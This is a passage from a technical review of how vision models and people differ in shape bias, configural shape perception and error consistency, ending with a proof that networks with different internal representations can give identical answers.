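The threshold for "distant" is also low, at more than two patches away. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so two steps cover 28 pixels, while a piece of the anagram is 64 pixels wide. With attention restricted in this way, many patches can't attend to the far side of their own piece. Some of the fall in the score may therefore come from disrupting local shape within the pieces, rather than the relations between them.

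"Sufficient" applies only to one block at a time, because the other blocks still had access to nearby patches. In a later experiment on four sizes of DINOv2 and ViT-B/16, the researchers blocked attention beyond two patches in all the blocks before or after a given point, and again found the largest changes around the middle blocks. Their graphs show the similarity between the altered and original class tokens, although they describe the result as a drop in the Configural Shape Score. A class token can change without changing the model's answer, so the evidence for an effect on the score itself still comes only from the two models in the first experiment.

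### How the models keep track of position

Attention by itself treats the patches as an unordered set, so a transformer must encode their positions separately. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each absolute position. Other versions use relative codes, which make the attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them.

Doshi and colleagues tested five other versions of ViT-B/16, all trained with class labels. The version with a simple relative position code scored 38.9 per cent, compared with 23.6 for the standard model. Versions with *rotary* codes, which rotate a patch's numbers by an angle that depends on its position, scored between 48.6 and 52.8 per cent. The rotary versions differed from one another by at most three pairs, but all scored far above the standard model. This is what one would expect if the score measures sensitivity to spatial relations.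 However, the researchers don't say whether the six versions were otherwise trained alike, so the position codes may not explain all of the improvement.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, extends this analysis by separating the activity that reflects a patch's position from the activity that reflects its content. In high-scoring models, the geometry of the positions stayed intact into deeper layers, while the content activity incorporated more and more context. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the same pattern in DINOv2, which preserves the layout of the two-dimensional grid through all its layers. A model needs something like this layout to represent an arrangement, but preserving it doesn't show that the model uses it to relate a head to a body.

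### Comparing activity between pictures

The attention experiment works only for transformers. To include the other models, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a model's activity was for three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces but different animals, such as a wolf and the elephant made from it
- different pieces and different animals, such as a wolf and an unrelated elephant
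- different pieces but the same animal, such as two unrelated wolves.

The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle, two wolves became more similar than a wolf and an unrelated elephant, and in later layers they also became more similar than pictures made of the same pieces. By the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar in every layer, and showing the same animal had only a slight effect at the end.

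The researchers summarised these comparisons with two numbers. *Piece influence* is the similarity of the first kind of pair minus that of the second. *Category influence* is how much more similar two pictures of the same animal are than two pictures of different animals. For example, if the three similarities in a layer are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, piece influence is 0 and category influence is 0.3.

| Correlation with the Configural Shape Score | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
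|---|---|---|
| Piece influence | −0.57 | −0.70 |
| Category influence | 0.83 | 0.80 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the last layers are so close to the model's answer. A model that names both pictures correctly must separate wolves from elephants by the readout, so it would be surprising if category influence and the score were unrelated. The DINOv2 models are a better test because they learned without labels and a separate classifier produced their answers. Their correlations were even stronger, at 0.94 for category influence and −0.86 for piece influence, but there were only eight models, all closely related.

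The changes from layer to layer are more informative, because the switch from pieces to animals in EVA-CLIP happens well before the readout. But Doshi and colleagues show these changes for only one high-scoring model and one low-scoring model.

There is also some doubt about whether the late layers represent the arrangement of parts, because two wolves share a category as well as a similar arrangement. A model could use the arrangement to recognise a wolf and then keep only the category. Its late activity would then be similar for any two wolves, whatever their posture. The result fits the claim that high scorers use configural shape to reach an answer, but it is weak evidence that their final representation is configural. Comparing wolves in similar and different postures would help to show whether the late layers keep the arrangement.

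### What a low score leaves open

A model with a low Configural Shape Score may still represent the arrangement of the pieces in its activity. ResNet-50's activity was more similar for two pictures made from the same pieces than for other pairs, but not necessarily identical. Hermann and colleagues had already found that shape could be decoded from this network's activity, even though the distances between its representations of pictures mostly followed texture. The obvious next test would be to train a simple classifier to name new anagrams from ResNet-50's activity, but Doshi and colleagues don't report one.

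A related study suggests that low-scoring models may contain more shape information than their answers reveal. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained to decode which parts of a picture belong to the object and which to the background. The classifiers still worked for most models, including some trained with class labels, when random textures replaced the original ones. This doesn't contradict the low scores, because separating an object from its background requires less than knowing how its parts are arranged.

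All the anagrams, including the 1,440 extra pairs, come from the same diffusion model. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that this model's biases may limit which arrangements the test covers. For instance, it may tend to produce animals in a few standard poses, which might be especially easy to recognise for models trained on large collections of web images. The agreement between the two sets of pairs can't rule this out, because both sets would share the same biases.

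Using another generator may not be simple. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) introduces a newer one and reports that it gives poor results for jigsaw arrangements and realistic pictures. No independent group appears to have repeated the anagram experiment yet, and the 2026 abstract comes from the same four researchers.

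## Models trained on very different data

SigLIP's lead over an ordinary vision transformer in the anagram test could come from its training images or from its objective (what the training rewards). Most comparisons between older and newer vision models are just as hard to interpret, because the training images, objective, architecture and image preprocessing usually all change together. A conclusion about networks trained on ImageNet, such as their bias toward texture, may depend on any of these four factors.

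### Fifty-two models on seventeen sets of pictures

The broadest comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared them with 85,120 trials from 90 people. Five of the sets are sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The other twelve apply distortions such as blur, noise or rotation. Twenty-four of the models were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, while the largest training set used for any model contained 940 million images.

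No model matched people's shape bias. The closest included ResNet-50s with adversarial training, whose shape bias rose steadily with the strength of that training. Vision transformers also had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. (Adversarial training hardly affects the Configural Shape Score, so the first of these results probably doesn't reflect configural shape.)

CLIP came closest to people on error consistency, with an average kappa of 0.281. Pairs of people average 0.43 on this benchmark, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

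The researchers then used a regression to estimate how data, architecture and objective affect kappa. Large training sets had the clearest effect. Transformers also did somewhat better than convolutional networks, while the objective had no significant effect by itself. But the models with large training sets also differed from the rest in other ways. Some pairs of models in the published results come closer to differing in only one respect.

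| Model | Training | Kappa with people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.208 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million images, weak labels | 0.211 | 68% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 14 million images | 0.240 | 65% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.192 | 58% |
| ResNet-101, modified | 14 million images | 0.252 | 67% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 0.222 | 71% |
| ViT-L | 14 million images | 0.206 | 73% |
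| ResNet-50, second version | ImageNet | 0.178 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, second version | ImageNet, strong adversarial training | 0.240 | 50% |

With more data, kappa was higher for the modified ResNets, almost unchanged for the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images, and slightly lower for the large transformer. Some of these apparent effects of data could come from details of the training or from chance, because the kappas of the two ordinary ResNet-50s differ by 0.03 even though the models share an architecture, an objective and a set of photographs. Adversarial training raised kappa by 0.06 without any new photographs.

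None of these pairs is perfectly matched. For example, the two transformers come from different code libraries, so their training may have differed in more than the number of images. The results still make it doubtful that a larger training set reliably produces more human-like errors.

The type of picture also matters. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly, and the models trained on the most data narrowed the gap. On sketches, some of these models agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve image sets, where the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy, more robust models didn't have higher kappas.

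A model whose accuracy is far below people's can't reach a high kappa, so some of the improvement on the first five sets may be due to a smaller accuracy gap. Models with more training data name more shapes correctly when the texture is missing or misleading. This limits how far the failures of ImageNet-trained networks generalise, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors come from a more human-like representation.

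### Why CLIP stands out

CLIP differs from a standard ResNet-50 in its data (400 million images), its objective (matching images with captions) and its architecture (a transformer). The researchers tried to find out which difference explains CLIP's higher kappa.

Noisy Student, a network that learned from 300 million images, named 83 per cent of the altered pictures correctly, but its kappa with people was only 0.169. A large training set therefore isn't enough to make a network err on the same pictures as people. The comparison doesn't isolate the amount of data, though, because Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network had generated. It was also more accurate than people, which by itself limits kappa.

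The researchers next tested whether CLIP might have benefited from better labels, since about 6 per cent of ImageNet's are wrong. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained two ResNet-50s from scratch, one on CLIP's top label for each picture and the other on its full set of probabilities. Neither was much more accurate on the altered pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, or much more consistent with people.

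This control changes only the labels, keeping the photographs and architecture the same. It makes label quality an unlikely explanation for CLIP's behaviour, but it doesn't test the effect of captions. A caption might mention an animal's pose or what it is standing on, whereas CLIP's labels for ImageNet were limited to the same 1,000 classes. The relabelling also didn't provide obviously better labels. The two networks correctly named 64 and 65 per cent of the original ImageNet test photographs, compared with 76.6 per cent for the standard ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained.

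Finally, the researchers tested a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer. It did poorly on almost everything except pictures with their coarse structure filtered out. Training on captions was therefore not enough for good performance either, and the researchers concluded that the objective and the architecture interact. With so few models to compare, such an interaction is hard to distinguish from the effect of a difference in size or training details.

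### Learning without labels

An earlier comparison better isolates the effect of the training objective. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 standard networks and eight self-supervised ones, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. In self-supervised training of this kind, a network receives two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps cropped and recoloured, and learns to produce similar activity for both and different activity for other photographs.

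On cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes, a self-supervised network and a standard one were about as consistent with each other as two networks of the same kind. Both kinds were much less consistent with people. Most self-supervised networks also classified by texture more often than by shape. This tendency was weakest in the three versions of SimCLR, where texture made up 58 to 61 per cent of counted answers, about the same as in the standard network Inception-v3.

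The networks also made similar errors under heavy noise. A standard ResNet-50 classified almost every image as "knife", and three self-supervised networks classified almost every image as "clock". Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training with labels isn't the underlying reason the networks put almost every image in one category.

That conclusion does not account for the readout. The classifiers added to the self-supervised networks were trained on ImageNet labels, so the labels could have caused the collapse through the last layer, even though the earlier layers never used them. A similar readout might also explain some of the shared errors on silhouettes and line drawings, since Qian and colleagues found that retraining the readout reduced the agreement between networks.

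SimCLR was unusually accurate on noisy and low-contrast pictures, which initially looked like a benefit of learning without labels. A 2021 study compared it with networks of the same architecture trained with labels on the same photographs, using the same crops, colour changes and blur. Only the training objective differed, and the networks trained with labels coped with distortion equally well.

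### Changing the training photographs

If networks make similar errors because they learned from the same photographs, networks trained on different photographs should make different errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* tests this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. One is another ResNet-50, trained on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, and the other three have different architectures but learned from ordinary ImageNet. The table gives each network's kappa with the standard ResNet-50.

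| Network | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Training the same architecture on repainted photographs lowered agreement more than switching to VGG-16 did. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same *shortcuts*, features that classify those images well enough but may fail on others. A flexible transformer can use the same shortcuts as a ResNet-50, but BagNet-9 often can't because it is limited to tiny patches.

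Some of the low kappas probably come from differences in accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 correctly names only 14 per cent of the line drawings. If the retrained network named 60 per cent correctly, the kappa between the two couldn't exceed 0.20, whichever drawings each got wrong. Training on repainted photographs also gives a network an advantage when the test pictures are repainted.

The change in training affects errors on silhouettes less, with a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.71 for VGG-16. Silhouettes contain no texture, so a network that has learned to give texture less weight may still respond to their outlines much as before. BagNet-9 has a kappa of 0.14 on silhouettes, although it was trained on ordinary ImageNet. Errors therefore depend on more than the training data, at least when the architecture severely limits what information a network can use.

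In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) reduced the effect of differences in accuracy by mostly comparing networks that classified between 74 and 78 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Of their 82 models, 51 differed in training settings, 17 in architecture, two in objective and 12 in training data. For each model, they counted the photographs that either it or a standard ResNet-50, but not both, classified correctly.

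This share was smallest when only the starting weights differed. It increased with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the objective, and was largest when the training data differed. But the models with the least overlap tended to differ in both data and objective, and only two models had a different objective and the same data. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of data from the effect of objective.

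ALIGN, trained on images with text, correctly named 75.5 per cent of the photographs, and the ResNet-50 named 76.5 per cent. Combining their predictions gave 83.4 per cent. If the combination was never right when both networks were wrong, at least one network was right on at least 83.4 per cent of the photographs. Their separate accuracies add up to 152 per cent, so both were right on at most 152 − 83.4 = 68.6 per cent, and only one was right on at least 83.4 − 68.6 = 14.8 per cent.

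Two independent networks with these accuracies would disagree in this way on about 36.5 per cent of photographs. The kappa between ALIGN and the ResNet-50 is therefore at most 1 − 14.8 / 36.5, or 0.59. It is probably lower, because combining two predictions doesn't always select the right one. Meding and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.7 whichever aspect of an ImageNet network they changed, so ALIGN's errors seem more distinctive.

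The differences partly depend on what the images show. A version of CLIP did better than the ResNet-50 on manufactured objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. A network with a different architecture but the same training data as the ResNet-50 showed no such pattern. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so it gives a network a lot of practice at telling similar animals apart. A network that mixes up two breeds may just have had less of that practice, and it may represent the shape of a dog equally well.

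Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also joined the internal representations of differently trained models and trained a classifier on the result. On another collection of photographs, the classifier reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.7 per cent for the best single model. They infer that each model had learned some features the other lacked. But the gain is small, and accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether those features concern shape.

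### How much children have seen

People also learn from experience, so their errors might become more distinctively human as they see more of the world. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested nine adults and 146 children aged four to fifteen. Some saw cue-conflict images, and others saw photographs with black and white specks or scrambled local detail.

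Children aged four to six already had a shape bias of 0.88, and the averages for all age groups were between 0.88 and 0.97. On photographs with specks, the average kappa between people of different ages was 0.361, compared with 0.127 between people and networks. (Adults had recognised the original photographs in earlier experiments, which favours people on accuracy.)

To compare how many images children and networks had seen, the researchers estimated how many times children had moved their eyes to a new point while awake. If each fixation counts as a new image, a child aged 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images, was about as accurate as these children on the distorted photographs. It went through its training set twice, so it processed 7.2 billion images, more than nine times as many as a child of that age.

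The estimate for children depends heavily on what counts as an image. Counting one every second gives roughly 250 million, and counting one every minute gives about 4 million. Even 779 million fixations could include thousands of nearly identical views of the same kitchen. But children also see objects move and can pick them up, which isn't possible with SWAG's photographs. The comparison is therefore more informative about how many images are needed than about which kind of experience would produce human-like errors.

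The youngest children's errors also seem to depend on the category. These children did nearly as well as adults on cars and aeroplanes, but recognised 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults. Huber and colleagues suggest that the children hadn't yet learned some of the categories. If so, some of their errors reflect missing knowledge of a category rather than a general difference in how they process shape.

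The five networks in the study, whose training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images, had little error consistency even with one another. Their average kappa peaked at only 0.18, at a low level of noise. This fits the idea that different data lead to different errors, but the networks also differed in architecture and accuracy. Each noise level had only 80 photographs, too few for a precise estimate.

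### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns have blurred, low-contrast vision with little colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on photographs that start out heavily degraded and gradually become sharper, gain contrast and turn from grey to full colour. The schedule follows measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25.

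Simulating contrast is the least obvious step. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. At a simulated age of *t* months, the method removes every pattern weaker than

*T* = *P*ₘₐₓ *β* (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1)

Here *P*ₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest pattern and *C* is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings *β* and *λ* determine how much is missing at birth and how quickly it returns. As *C* rises towards 1, the threshold falls to zero and all the patterns remain.

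The researchers trained ResNet-50s on mini-ecoset (280,000 images), ecoset (1.5 million) and ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with three schedules. DVD-P advances four months in each pass through the data, DVD-B two months and DVD-S one month, so DVD-S spends longest on degraded images. They tested all the networks on the same sharp images.

| Training images | Ordinary training | DVD-P | DVD-B | DVD-S |
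|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ecoset | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ecoset | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Shape bias rose in the same order on ImageNet. The shape biases are medians over the sixteen classes, so they aren't exactly comparable with those from other studies. On ecoset, DVD-P named 65.0 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly and the standard network 63.0 per cent, while DVD-B's accuracy was about four points lower. The DVD-B schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures and in networks that learned without labels.

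This is one of the cleanest comparisons available because only the quality of the pictures during training changes, while the photographs, labels, architecture and other training settings stay the same. The order also matters, since networks that received the same levels of degradation in a random order ended up with a weaker preference for shape.

Lu and colleagues also tested each part of the schedule separately. Shape bias was 0.85 with all three parts, 0.73 with contrast alone and 0.41 with blur alone. They take this as evidence that contrast matters more than blur. But the two effects aren't fully separate, because removing weak patterns also blurs a photograph somewhat, since fine detail usually has less power than coarse structure.

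### Shapes hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues then used IllusionBench, which tests shape recognition without swapping textures. In its 6,874 pictures, the contents of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the shape of an object, such as a teapot. The test measures how often a model's answer matches the hidden shape and how often it matches the scene.

| Model | Answers matching the hidden shape |
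|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3% |
| CLIP with a transformer | 15.5% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.2% |

Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text and produce text. They were trained on far more data than the ResNet-50s, but DVD-S identified more of the hidden shapes than they did. Newer models have since replaced all three.

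Their low scores also don't show that they couldn't see the shapes. According to the paper's main text, the researchers explicitly asked these models to find the shape, but the prompt in the methods section only tells them to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the picture and answer with nothing else. A model that detected both a forest and a teapot could reasonably have named something from the forest. Asking "What object do the trees form?" would better test whether the model can recognise the shape.

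DVD-S's answers matched the scene for 20.1 per cent of pictures, compared with about 60 per cent for most other models. They matched neither the shape nor the scene for about 44 per cent. Compared with those models, DVD-S gave fewer scene answers and more correct shape answers, but it also made many more errors of other kinds.

The researchers also used t-SNE to map activity in the layer before the readout. This method draws a flat map on which pictures with similar activity usually appear close together. In DVD-trained networks, pictures with the same hidden shape formed clusters. In an ordinary ResNet-50, in CLIP and in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, pictures mostly clustered by scene.

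This supports the claim that the training changed the internal representation as well as the answers. It also adds to the evidence that a high shape bias after stylised training doesn't guarantee a representation organised by overall shape. But t-SNE can't show that shape is missing from the other networks, because it mainly displays the strongest similarities. One could test that directly by training a classifier to identify the hidden shapes from the same activity, as Hermann and colleagues did for cue-conflict images.

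Lu and colleagues describe the learned features as configural. The hidden shapes require a model to combine information over a large area, but it might still recognise a teapot from its spout alone, so anagrams would be a stricter test.

### Blurring the test pictures

A network can also behave more like people without any training. The main example began with *generative classifiers*, which use a picture-generating model to recognise objects. With a diffusion model such as Google's Imagen, the classifier adds noise to a picture and checks which description, such as "a cat" or "an elephant", best helps the model predict the noise.

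In 2023, Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99 and that its errors matched people's with a kappa of 0.31, the highest at the time. They suggested that learning to generate pictures, or the noise used in training, might explain this. If so, human vision might also rely on a generative process.

Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler difference in image size. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, while most of the other models receive pictures of 224 by 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. To test whether this could explain the results, they shrank or blurred the test pictures for an OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP), which doesn't generate images.

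| Observer | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures raised OpenCLIP's shape bias by 0.31, closing about four fifths of its original gap to Imagen. OpenCLIP's kappa with people rose above Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the lower resolution is enough to explain Imagen's human-like behaviour.

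The experiment shows that a generative objective isn't necessary for these scores. The researchers didn't run Imagen on higher-resolution images, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the lower resolution contributed to Imagen's own scores. With both models at 64 by 64, Imagen's shape bias is still 0.08 higher, which could come from its objective, data or architecture, but its error consistency is no higher.

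Accuracy may account for some of the rise in kappa. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, exactly the human average, and kappa can go higher when two observers are equally accurate. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail gave low kappas, but it lowered accuracy much more than blurring did. A better control would be another distortion that lowers OpenCLIP's accuracy to 72 per cent.

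The researchers' explanation is that blurring makes a network's input more like what people see. When an image is shown for 200 milliseconds, people are less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse structure. A filter based directly on measurements of human contrast sensitivity raised kappa to 0.365, about as much as the best blur. The explanation also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people often couldn't name the texture in cue-conflict images.

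OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 even though its weights were the same in every condition. A difference in shape bias between two models therefore isn't enough to show that their training data or objectives gave them different representations of shape. The difference could also come from the size of the input or the way an architecture divides it up. Blurring had a stronger effect in OpenCLIP transformers with 14-pixel patches than in those with 32-pixel patches. Researchers need to hold the detail in the input constant before they attribute a difference between models to data or objective.

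The same explanation might partly apply to the networks trained on an infant's view. They were tested on sharp pictures, so their training must have changed how they process an image, but they may mostly have learned to ignore fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures for an ordinary ResNet-101, it reached a shape bias of 0.80, close to the scores of the DVD-B networks on sharp ones. Blurring the hidden-shape pictures for an ordinary ResNet-50 would help show whether DVD training does more than teach a network to ignore fine detail. If the ordinary network then named as many shapes as DVD-S, the benefit would probably come from filtering out detail rather than from a new way of combining the parts.

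## Networks that make identical errors with different internal representations

Blurring the test pictures changed OpenCLIP's errors without changing its weights. Conversely, two networks can represent every picture differently and still give identical answers, much as Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list. A short algebraic proof shows that this holds for any record of answers, however detailed.

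### Changing the representation but not the answers

Take a network with two layers of weights and nothing else. The first layer multiplies an image *x* by a matrix *W*₁, which gives the hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x*. The second multiplies *h* by *W*₂, which gives the class scores. Now choose any invertible matrix *Q*, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *Q*⁻¹, undoes. Replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The scores are then

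*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The modified network gives the same answers as the original for every possible image, although its hidden activity has changed from *h* to *Qh*. Accuracy, confusion matrices, error consistency, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score depend only on the answers, so none of them can distinguish the two networks.

Suppose a picture of a cat produces the hidden activity (1, 0) and a picture of an elephant produces (0, 1). The readout uses these numbers directly as the scores for "cat" and "elephant". The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the hidden activity by *Q* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second number to the first. The cat stays at (1, 0), the elephant moves to (1, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The new readout, *Q*⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], subtracts the second number from the first,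 so the elephant's scores are still (0, 1).

If *Q* instead adds ten times the second number to the first, the elephant moves to (10, 1) and the similarity rises to 0.995. If *Q* subtracts ten times the second number, the similarity is −0.995. The network's representations of the cat and the elephant can therefore be almost identical, unrelated or nearly opposite without any change in its answers.

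Most vision models also have nonlinear steps between their layers. A common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and most choices of *Q* would interfere with it. But multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten still leaves the output unchanged. If two pictures produce (3, 1) and (1, 3), rescaling the first unit this way changes them to (30, 1) and (10, 3) and raises their similarity from 0.6 to 0.97.

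### When the task fixes the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a task as well as possible. They divided these solutions into four classes according to what the weights minimise besides the training error.

| Class of solution | What else it minimises | Do the training data fix the similarities between images? |
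|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the product *W*₂*W*₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of *W*₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | Yes |

The first two classes allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activity. In one example, a network had to place 16 items in a hierarchy, so that a pea counted as alive, a plant and a vegetable. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved this task while the hidden activity for the 16 items formed a drawing of an elephant, and the similarities between the items' hidden activity didn't reflect the hierarchy at all.

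In the last two classes, solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the activity, which leaves distances unchanged. Braun and colleagues call these representations *task-specific* and the others *task-agnostic*. The two task-specific classes still differ from each other. In the hierarchy example, the similarities in a minimum representation-norm solution reflected the hierarchy, while those in a minimum weight-norm solution also reflected how similar the inputs were.

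The researchers then asked what might push a network towards a task-specific representation. In these linear networks, neither good generalisation nor robustness to input noise can, because both depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which *Q* doesn't change.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, does more damage when the hidden activity or *W*₂ is large, because the hidden activity multiplies any error in *W*₂, and *W*₂ multiplies any error in *W*₁. In the cat and elephant example, the squared hidden activities add up to 2 and so do the squared readout weights, for a total of 4. After the first *Q*, each sum is 3 and the total is 6. The same weight noise therefore does 50% more damage to the second network, ignoring a small term that is equal for both. Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under this kind of noise.

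They tested whether similar results hold in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped its activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. The change preserved only the labels the network chose for the training images, so the original and altered networks might still make different errors on new images.

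Rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing weights preserved the output exactly for every image. These changes could also make the similarities task-agnostic. With noise in the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. With noise in the input, they did no worse than the originals. A fourth change, which altered only the weights for input patterns that never occurred in training, made the network more sensitive to input noise. Unusual test pictures might therefore reveal the fourth change but not the first three.

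Comparing networks' internal activity directly can also mislead. Braun and colleagues simulated linear networks whose weights drifted from one solution to another. How well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on the class of solution, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. A high prediction score between a network layer and an animal's neurons, or between two network layers, is therefore weak evidence by itself that they process images in the same way.

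### Claims about information and claims about geometry

*Q* changes angles, distances and nearest neighbours, but it doesn't change what a linear classifier can recover. If a classifier with weights *v* detects a cat's outline by computing *v* · *h*, then the weights (*Q*⁻¹)ᵀ*v* give exactly the same result from *Qh*. (A classifier trained on few images, or penalised for large weights, may do worse on one version than on the other.)

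It therefore matters whether a claim about shape concerns the information in a network's activity or the geometry of that activity. The finding that shape is decodable from texture-biased networks and the claim that networks have "no access to global object shapes" both concern information. The description of ResNet-50's representation as "texture-based" is fair only as a claim about geometry. The cosine similarities between anagrams and the distances between letters in AlexNet also measure geometry. Another network could give all the same answers but differ on any of these geometric measures.

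If a network gives different answers to two pictures, its activity must differ between them. So a model that correctly names both a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces must have some information about how the pieces are arranged, assuming that cropping and similar clues don't give the answer away.

Two networks that make identical errors can differ in the information they represent as well as in its geometry. *Q* alone changes only the geometry, but a hidden unit with no outgoing weights could record exactly where the elephant's trunk is without ever affecting an answer.

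### Asking for more than sixteen categories

A more detailed task leaves less room for such differences. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise by measuring how much a particular kind of classifier can learn from a representation. If *V* is the set of permitted classifiers, the *usable information* that a representation *Z* provides about an answer *Y* is

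*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

The first term is the lowest average loss a permitted classifier can achieve without the representation, and the second is the lowest with it. With sixteen equally common classes, the first term is 4 bits. If the best linear classifier reduces the loss to 1 bit, the representation provides 3 bits of linearly usable information.

Almudévar and Ortega count two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer beyond what the other provides. They prove that exact similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, if one representation can replace the other when a classifier chooses among 100 classes, it can still do so after those classes are merged into 20 groups.

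The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 100 classes, which are sorted into 20 groups. They trained a small connecting layer to feed one network's activity into another network's readout, then compared the accuracy with the second network's own. The networks were almost always at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. The few exceptions occurred where similarity was already very high, and the researchers attribute them to training noise.

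On a shape test, two networks might both contain enough information to identify a dog, while only one distinguishes a sitting dog from a standing one. Testing for posture too would reveal the difference. If the test required more and more detail, the task would eventually be to reconstruct the whole image. Two representations that are similar on that task are similar on every task whose answer depends only on the image.

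But the theorem concerns what classifiers could extract, not which mistakes the networks make with their own readouts, so matching errors on sixteen categories aren't enough to establish even the coarse kind of similarity. A richer task wouldn't determine the geometry either. *h* and *Qh* are equivalent even for reconstructing the image if *V* includes all linear maps, but usually not if it includes only rotations. Two standard measures of similarity between networks, CKA and RSA, closely followed a score that allowed only rotation and uniform scaling (*R*² of 0.94 and 0.91), so a low value on either may reflect a difference that a linear readout could undo.

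The experiments compared 58 image networks, but only within broad types, such as one convolutional network with another. They included no transformers.

### Networks whose outputs are almost the same

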